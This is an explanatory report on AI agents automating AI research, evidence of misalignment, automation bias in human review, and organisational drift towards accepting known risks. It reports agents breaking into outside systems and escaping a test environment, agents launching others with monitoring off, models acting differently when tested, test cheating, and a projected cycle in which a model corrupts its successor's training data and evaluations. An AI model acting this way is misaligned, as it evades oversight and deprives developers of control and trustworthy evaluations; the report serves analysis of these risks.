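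Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. Removing the wait could make each session about five times as fast, but an idle session does not necessarily hold up the company's research, because one engineer can run many sessions at once.

Computing power limits research too, since many experiments need scarce chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall rate of AI progress. Anthropic had thought this would take a far larger boost to productivity.

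METR later tried to measure the actual effect by studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff from August to October 2026. On 5 November it reported that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

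In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight. By Amdahl's law, they are compatible with a much smaller effect on the company as a whole. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that human researchers remained in control and mainly used AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

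KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Readers cannot fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made checking harder, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removal leaves the public relying on the judgement of the few people who saw the data.

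Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that keeps a slow human check may fall behind one that drops it. Anthropic expects that an early lead could become lasting once models help build their successors. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for ways to slow development across the industry. In the text reproduced by Clark, they wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

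### Evidence that the agents are misaligned

In 2026, AI agents at several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, entered outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation. Their developers had not intended this, so the agents were misaligned in the sense of acting against developer intent, unless the cause was a simple mistake about where they were allowed to go. This distinction has been disputed. Anthropic told the US Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that statement. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

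In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. METR assessed that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and agreed with the rating as a best guess. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

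METR's review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. The review's reasoning matters more for the future than its verdict. Good safeguards could keep working as models improve, at least for a while, but a limit on what models can do will disappear if they become capable enough. METR's later estimate of the acceleration makes this more pressing.

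Testing a model for misalignment is also difficult. Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned model, Hacker-Opus, and standard alignment tests could not distinguish it from the company's normal models. Some models detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Both problems make a good test result weaker evidence for giving an agent authority.

### How a misaligned model could shape its successor

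The most serious possibility in the Apollo report is a "misalignment cycle". This is a projection, and Pistillo and colleagues give no example of a complete cycle. It would work as follows:

1. A company gives research work to a model without knowing that the model is misaligned.
2. The model influences how the company trains the next one. It might corrupt the examples that teach the new model which answers people prefer, or hold back research on alignment.
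3. The model also interferes with the tests, so the company does not notice that the new model is misaligned.
4. The company gives the new model more work and more authority because it is more capable, and the process begins again.

AI companies already use agents to create some of the data for training and testing new models, and to summarise and analyse test results. OpenAI's agents have also started other agents with monitoring switched off. But deliberately passing on a hidden aim to a new model would be much harder than breaking one rule. An agent would need to pursue the aim through many separate tasks, corrupt enough data to affect the new model, and avoid detection by the monitors and any researcher who looked closely at the results.

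An AI could also pass on its flaws to its successor without planning to. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent that cheats on tests to write new ones for training the next model. If the new tests don't catch the shortcuts the agent itself takes, the next model will learn to cheat more often. This seems more likely than deliberate sabotage, but also easier to correct once someone notices that the new model cheats.

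Agents that do good work on alignment could also make their successors safer, and Anthropic's April experiment was on a safety problem. Developers have already reduced cheating in some newer models. Much depends on whether safety or capabilities research gains more from automation. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the share used for AI-led research, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company called these figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities research if it served safety and capabilities equally.

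*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, warns that extreme scenarios of runaway progress may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Outsiders know little about automated research beyond what companies choose to publish. That uncertainty is a reason to collect better evidence, such as results from tests with planted flaws, before agents take over more of the work, though it does not make runaway progress likely.

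### Pauses, approvals and outside evaluators

AI companies accept much of this concern. OpenAI has said that nobody yet knows how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself, though it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Amodei defends staying at the frontier as a "race to the top", in which a leading company can show that careful development is possible and push others to raise their standards. In his reply to critics, he listed sacrifices Anthropic had made, including waiting months to release its Mythos-class models widely. The argument is plausible for safeguards that rivals can see and copy. It is weaker for research inside the company, because rivals may notice how fast it is progressing more easily than how careful it is being.

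OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had already paused some training that summer. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that training now ran without live internet access and that a central system could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would be much faster than two and a half hours, but someone still has to notice the problem and give the order.

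On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The announcement came days after AI executives argued publicly over whether people should ever hand power to AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay may matter mainly because it shows that a leading company can stop, and because it gives staff time to fix known weaknesses.

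These pauses interrupted training but did not reverse the delegation. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code kept growing between May and November, while companies disclosed several intrusions by their agents and added controls.

Outside evaluators could show whether the new controls are adequate. In September, AI companies signed an accord at the White House that committed them to independent audits, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the accord is voluntary and that companies still control much of what outsiders see. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. At OpenAI, Apollo began a four-month pilot to examine whether models might act against users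 and whether safeguards would catch them. Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too far for it to reach a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026).

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

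Anthropic is considering a requirement that humans review and approve certain decisions as AI takes on more of its research, but it has not said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of decisions they will never delegate to AI, such as starting large training runs, deploying models internally and shutting agents down. They also propose testing the human approvers with deliberately flawed recommendations. A company that intends to keep these approvals would do well to say so publicly before they become the slowest step in its research.

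## Whether human review works, and how known faults become accepted

UnitedHealth says only its doctors deny care, Bamboo Health says the prescriber decides, and Anthropic recommends that people check an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems. All three companies rely on human review, in which a person checks a system's output before or after it takes effect. Review keeps people in control only if reviewers tend to object when the system is wrong and the organisation then acts on the objection. Psychologists have tested for decades whether reviewers object, and sociologists have studied how organisations fail to act when they do.

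### When people follow software and when they drop it

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated automation bias in a 1999 experiment. All the students in a simulated flight monitored gauges that were always accurate, and some also had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The aid was usually right, but when it missed an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges.

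Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, measured how far people move towards advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then saw another estimate and revised their guess. Everyone saw the same estimate, but it was labelled as coming either from an algorithm or from other people. On average, people moved 45% of the way toward the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The preference for the algorithm shrank when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals relied on the algorithm less than the general public did, which made their estimates less accurate.

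In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had found what looks like the opposite. Their participants forecast, for example, how well business students would do, and chose whether a cash bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Most people who had not seen the model at work chose the model. People who had watched it make forecasts, and so had seen some of its mistakes, were much less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Participants lost more trust in the model than in a person after the same mistake.

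The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants never learned how accurate the advice was, while Dietvorst's saw the model make mistakes. People tend to defer to software until they see it fail, and then they may give up on it too quickly. Having their own judgement to fall back on also makes them more willing to reject it.

Users of NarxCare's scores and of flattering chatbots seldom see the systems' mistakes, so aversion to systems they have seen make mistakes will not protect people in these cases. It may also lead them to abandon a better system whose mistakes are easier to notice.

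In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported a way to overcome the aversion. People were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This is useful if the model is good, but it also means that a small amount of human control can make a system more acceptable without making it much safer.

### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

An AI agent does much of the work and argues for its choices as it goes, rather than just supplying a number. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial of how this affects experts. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic and the third was in its fellowship programme.

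Fifty analysts used Claude Code to study data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. All the analysts had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what. They had to recommend whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. The cooperative's board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

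The analysis required four choices, each between two defensible options. For each analyst and each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had to argue honestly for its option, without distorting the data, and back down if the evidence went against it. The descriptions of the options in the table come from Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), and the results come from a news report, Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

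| Choice | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | By each farm's production, or every farm equally | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences in levels, or compare changes over time | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% |

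Such choices can decide the recommendation. Suppose the service raises costs by 3% and yield per hectare by 5%. The gain in yield per hectare is above the board's threshold, but the gain in yield per unit of cost is only about 2% (1.05 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 1.02), which is below it.

The average across the four choices was 86%. An analyst who ignored the agent completely would still have matched its coin toss half the time, so the right comparison is 50%. If the agent settled some share *s* of the choices, and analysts made the rest without regard to it, then:

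s + (1 − s) ÷ 2 = 0.86, so s = 0.72

This agrees with the trial's main result, that an option was 72 percentage points more likely to win when the agent favoured it. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already taken a side when the agent gave its view switched in 60% of cases when it disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when it favoured the opposite. The main statistical model estimated the difference at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that this was a one-tailed test, which makes a result look more significant than the usual two-tailed test would. By that stage the analysts had an estimate to compare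 with the board's threshold, but the agent had already influenced that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the options the agent had favoured in the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

TecnoAndroid objects that someone who follows a persuasive and methodologically sound argument has not necessarily given up her autonomy. That is a fair point about any individual analyst. Because every option was defensible, the 86% figure is not an error rate, and it doesn't measure how often the analysts would have accepted a plainly wrong method. But the argument each analyst heard was chosen at random, so an agent favouring the other option would probably have persuaded most of the same analysts to accept that option instead.

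The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their written justifications, 77% repeated the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the rest. An organisation therefore cannot find out whether its reviewers are independent by asking them.

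Another 11 analysts worked without AI, but they are not a control group, because they chose to do so and had less experience on average. Six of the 11 made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes, against 65 for those who used it. The agent may well have improved the quality of the work while also making the judgement calls.

The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences and tested only one task, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary work. It could also be worse in one respect, because a commercial model may favour the same option for everyone who consults it, whereas the trial's coin tosses spread the agents' influence evenly over both options. Several teams could then reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese account of the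 trial, describes this risk.

### Wrong advice, and advice that changed nothing

Other experiments in 2026 did test bad advice. TecnoAndroid describes one by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they did not know. People who saw the AI's deliberately wrong suggestions were far less likely to admit ignorance. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only a little.

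Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues on more personal decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. The 233 participants rated four options before and after consulting an AI adviser. The researchers had designed one option to be best and secretly instructed some advisers to promote an inferior one. Those advisers raised the odds that people preferred the inferior option roughly five- to eightfold, and most people still called them helpful. In the financial scenarios, 79% to 87% of people called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. Because the researchers deliberately misaligned these advisers with their users, the results show how vulnerable people are to such systems, but not how common the systems are.

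People do not always follow AI advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed the average amount they chose to give. Most adults already have a view on giving to charity, and this decision involved real money, whereas few people have strong feelings about how to weight farms in a statistical analysis. The advice may still have influenced some participants, since making some more generous and others less so could leave the average unchanged.

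### Expertise, warnings and the loss of skill

An obvious response is to use expert reviewers and warn them about automation bias. The European Union's AI Act partly takes this approach. It will require that people who oversee high-risk systems can stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on those systems.

*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) collects evidence against expecting much from human review. In one experiment, estate agents and students valued houses after seeing asking prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices swayed the agents as much as the students, but the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it. In a study published in March 2026, people wrote essays on contentious issues with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. Their opinions moved towards that side, and warning them beforehand made no difference. When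 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas, the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they had the software.

Six readers are a small group, and the house prices did not come from an AI. Requarth acknowledged in May 2026 that nobody had tracked whether scientists' thinking shifts when they use AI in their own field. The October trial came closer to this by having professionals do a familiar kind of analysis, and their experience and self-rated expertise did not reliably protect them.

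Relying on AI may also erode the expertise that reviewers need. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI during colonoscopies to highlight adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI.

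This is the result one would expect if the doctors had grown used to waiting for the software to point things out. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the earlier unaided rate. Since randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, a loss of skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months, then compare both groups' detection rates without it.

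Programmers report a similar worry. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 in depth. Some feared losing the deeper skills they need to write and check code, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*, and one said producing results so quickly left little time to learn. The study relied on self-reports and did not measure their skills. If these fears are justified, each year of successful delegation leaves the company with reviewers who are less able to tell when an agent has gone wrong.

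### Oversight rules that protect the system

The legal scholar Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human review can itself do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, for instance by noticing and overriding wrong outputs. The evidence suggested that people mostly could not. The policies still let governments adopt faulty or controversial software by promising that a person would make the final decision. When something went wrong, agencies and suppliers could blame that person, who usually had little say over how the system was designed or used.

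Private companies can use the same defence. When Bamboo Health and UnitedHealth say that clinicians make the decisions, they also make those clinicians responsible for the refusals and denials.

Green would keep human reviewers, so his proposal allows for the possibility that an imperfect reviewer is better than none and that people wrongly accused of fraud at least need a human being to argue with. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he wants it to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that tests support the proposed form of oversight. The public could then approve or reject the plan. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test than his claim about reviewers, since nobody has counted the systems that governments would have rejected without a promise of human review. The 2018 experiment on adjustable forecasts makes it more plausible, because a little control was enough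 to make people accept the forecasts.

### When reviewers do catch errors

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

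The hotline staff had information that was not in the score, including what the caller had just told them. The nurses who objected to nH Predict's discharge dates could see the patient. But a tester approving an agent's hundredth command sees only the command's text and may not know what it will do.

Whether human review helps also depends on who is better at the task. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. As models improve, people will therefore have less to contribute by rechecking each output, though they can still judge whether the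 system has the right goal. Rechecking Impact Pro's cost predictions, for example, would not have exposed its fault, because the predictions were accurate.

Reviewers also need time. Pistillo and colleagues note that when agents produce more than people can read, reviewers must either rubber-stamp the work or hand the review to more AI. AI companies have already reported that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

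After the October trial, the researchers suggested that an agent could present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. The first idea seems more promising, because analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. But more of them might have held out if they had first written down their reasons.

None of this helps if the organisation ignores the reviewer. Case managers at naviHealth marked patients as unready to leave, and doctors ended their care anyway. Lawyers warned the Australian government about income averaging before Robodebt began.

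### The Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can keep accepting a fault that its own staff have documented. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the American space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through one joint.

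NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that the seals were not working as intended. The design was meant to keep hot gas from ever reaching them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the sealing rings. They calculated that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal the joint, and noted that there was a second ring behind the first. They judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. When later flights came back with more erosion, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

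Vaughan describes a repeating sequence that she calls the normalisation of deviance. A sign of danger appears, and the organisation formally acknowledges it. Engineers review the evidence and find a reason to accept the risk, the organisation records that decision, and the shuttle flies. Each safe return then becomes evidence in the next review.

On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA's managers challenged their data, which were incomplete, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the rules and sincerely believed the launch was safe. She had expected to find what sociologists call "amoral calculators", managers who weighed the consequences of breaking safety rules and knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule.

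### Four mechanisms in AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the companies that build advanced AI. It draws on *Challenger*, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and identifies four mechanisms.

*Production pressure* makes safety checks look like obstacles. At NASA it reversed the burden of proof, so engineers had to show that a launch was unsafe when managers should have had to show it was safe. Barkett and colleagues see the same reversal in the race between AI companies and between the United States and China. OpenAI's decision to launch its April 2025 update fits this description, because the company relied on good metrics and did not treat its testers' vague unease as a reason to wait.

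*False assurance from past success* means taking the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. When an AI model passes its evaluations and causes no visible trouble, the company takes this as support for both the model and the evaluations. In July 2026, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents combined several exploits to escape a test environment and compromised another organisation's live systems. That should have ended any assurance based on a clean record. OpenAI's decision afterwards to cut its training runs off from the live internet is more telling evidence of whether it did.

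*Structural secrecy* means that ordinary divisions of labour keep information from people who could act on it, even when nobody hides anything. At Three Mile Island, operators had become used to handling small faults informally, without reporting them. When a valve stuck open, confusing instruments left them unable to work out what was happening. Barkett and colleagues' evidence for AI companies includes safety researchers who resigned in public, complaining that products came first. The resignations show disagreement, but they do not show that information failed to reach leaders, who may have heard the warnings and rejected them. A naviHealth manager's statement that the company had never known of its staff's complaints describes a better example, if it was true.

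The last mechanism is the *erosion of independent oversight*. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that pushed the plane's nose down when the software calculated that the climb was too steep. During development, the company gave the software more control over the plane and made it depend on a single sensor. Boeing employees acting for the American aviation regulator did much of the safety certification, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers' concerns. The 737 MAX stayed in service after a faulty sensor reading led to a crash in October 2018, and a second crash followed in March 2019.

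AI companies also write, run and enforce many of their own safety tests. Strong outside oversight of AI never existed, so "erosion" is not quite the right word for this. Outside oversight has recently increased slightly, through voluntary audits and embedded evaluators.

### Reasoning from three disasters

Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, as investigators do after disasters. The researchers acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure, which leaves a large gap in the argument.

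In a hypothetical group of 100 organisations that run dangerous technology, three had a disaster, and all three had the four mechanisms. If 80 of the other 97 had them too, finding the mechanisms in an AI company would raise its probability of disaster only from 3% to 3 in 83, or 3.6%. If just ten of the 97 had them, the probability would rise to 3 in 13, or 23%. We cannot tell from the three disasters which case is true, because all the missing information is about organisations that did not fail.

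Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it covered: oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They take this as support for their argument, and it does suggest that AI companies are probably susceptible too. But if the dynamics are present almost everywhere, finding them at a company is weak evidence that it is heading for disaster.

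The comparison with engineering also has limits, some of which Barkett and colleagues point out. An engineer can remove an O-ring and measure its erosion, but the boundary between odd and dangerous behaviour in an AI model is often unclear. AI companies discuss these risks much more openly than NASA or Boeing did. That may help, although NASA's engineers had discussed the O-rings for years.

One proposal is to test the theory before a disaster by looking at when and how a company changes its safety rules. If the company is learning, it would change them when it gets new information about safety, and its thresholds would become clearer or stricter. If it is normalising deviance, the changes would follow competitors' moves, and the rules would become more permissive.

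Anthropic's record is mixed by this test. Its critic Nathan Calvin points out that the third version of its main safety policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, as thezvi recounts. Amodei replied with a list of costly choices, including strict filters on biology and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. The weaker commitment fits the normalisation pattern, especially since competition is what makes a company wary of acting alone. But outsiders can see and criticise a published rule change, whereas Vaughan's engineers changed their standard gradually and hardly noticed. To settle the matter, someone would need to classify many policy revisions from several companies and compare their timing with safety incidents and competitors' releases.

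### What a thousand quiet runs prove

A clean record is evidence of safety, but usually weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose a company has run an agent 1,000 times without a serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record does not rule out at 95% confidence:

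p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But a company that relied on this record and ran the agent a million times could not rule out 3,000 failures. It would need about three million uneventful runs to support a failure rate below one in a million. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. By the same formula, the 24 safe flights before it were compatible with a loss rate of nearly 12% per flight.

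The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. If a company's reviewers noticed failures at that rate, 1,000 runs without a reported failure would support only an upper limit of 0.003 ÷ 0.136, or about 2.2%, on the failure rate. That allows up to about 22,000 failures in a million runs. Poor review lets failures through and also leaves a clean record, which makes the next approval easier.

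Runs are seldom independent. A thousand runs on the same ten tasks provide little evidence of how an agent will behave on a different task, and an agent that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently when the test is over.

The count of runs starts again with each new model. The new model may resemble its predecessor, so the old record still provides some evidence about it, but nobody can calculate how much from the number of runs. A company that replaces its model every few months and gives each one more access may never collect enough evidence about any of them. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend treating past deployments as precedent rather than proof, and asking for new evidence of safety for each generation.

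### Drift, calculation and justified trust

Some organisations correct known faults rather than accept them. Hospitals gave up on Watson, OpenAI withdrew within days an update that made its model flatter users, and the Dutch student grants agency stopped using its risk profile. In each case, the people who could switch the system off either were affected by its faults themselves or came under public pressure. Robodebt's victims also complained publicly, but the scheme continued for nearly three years, so publicity is not always enough.

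Organisations can also keep a faulty system for reasons that have little to do with normalisation. Facebook declined changes that might reduce engagement after its own staff had explained the harm, and the Australian government had counted on Robodebt's savings. These decisions look more like the calculation that Vaughan ruled out at NASA. The remedies differ because fines and lawsuits can change a calculation but have less effect on people who believe their system is safe. Those people need evidence that someone else produced, and colleagues with the authority to stop them.

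Users who stop checking their coding agents are a better example of drift, though some of them may be right to stop. Justified trust and normalisation can feel the same to the person involved. The difference depends on whether anyone looked for failures in a way that could have found them, whether the evidence concerns the current version under current conditions, and whether the standard stayed the same once the results came in. To build these checks into an organisation, Barkett and colleagues suggest requiring a written answer to each safety objection, letting staff report near misses anonymously and without blame, and moving a system to the next stage of release only when there is positive evidence that it is safe.

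Anthropic's case for its auto mode meets part of this standard. The planted commands gave the software a real chance to fail, so the test justifies some trust in how it handles commands of that kind, but less in how it handles subtler overreach. Bamboo Health also tested its overdose score properly, but kept the original version in general use after it did badly.

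## From separate deployments to a lasting loss of human control

A health system that relies on a poor overdose score can still buy different software, and the state that regulates it can still change the law. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that losing control at one level need not mean losing it at the levels above. But the last steps of the UK government's 2023 argument suggest that a great many handovers could leave humanity unable to change course, even though nobody chose that outcome. Although this has never happened, there is some evidence about most of the argument's premises.

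### Five premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisations will go on delegating decisions to AI systems, because each handover makes sense to whoever makes it.
2. Many of these systems will pursue what their owners can measure, and the difference between that and what people want will do more damage as the systems improve.
3. Competition will punish organisations that hold back.
4. Once companies and governments can manage without people's work, people will lose much of the influence that their work gave them.
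5. By the time the loss is obvious, people will find it too expensive, or impossible, to take the decisions back.

If all five premises are true, people could lose control permanently without anyone having chosen it. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all five are true at about 33% (0.8⁵). At 50% each, the figure is about 3%. Modest differences over the premises can therefore produce very different conclusions, which may partly explain why experts disagree so much. Even if the figure is low, people could lose control in other ways.

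### How quickly decisions change hands

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the first premise. They distinguish what AI can do from what organisations let it do, and expect the second to change over decades, especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for comparison, took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think firms have a selfish reason to keep control, since a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth buying. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

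Evidence from courts gives them some support. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score in bail decisions. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that this led to only a small increase in releases, and that the change faded as judges returned to their old habits.

Software development has moved much faster, as the rapid growth of AI-led research at Anthropic shows. But AI companies are unusual customers because they understand the product better than anyone else and don't need a regulator's permission to use it on their own code.

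The claim about incentives holds where a firm pays for its system's mistakes, which is roughly why hospitals gave up on Watson. When nH Predict's forecast was too short, the patient paid for the extra weeks of care, so the insurer had less reason to mind. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice such cases and make rules about them, but it would not change who pays for the mistakes.

### Bail decisions in New York

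Many people would welcome more delegation. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports supporters' argument that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. By the same reasoning, refusing to hand over a decision that a machine makes better could be irrational or even unethical.

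Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues tested a case of this kind in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk, using the records of more than 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

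The researchers could not directly compare the model's choices with the judges', because nobody knows whether a person in jail would have turned up in court. But cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. So the researchers took the people lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they could observe. They had the model pick the riskiest of them to jail until it had jailed as large a share as a stricter judge. The people the model left free missed fewer court dates than those the stricter judges left free.

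In a simulation for the city, the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. Leaving the decision to humans here does harm, much of it to people jailed for no good reason.

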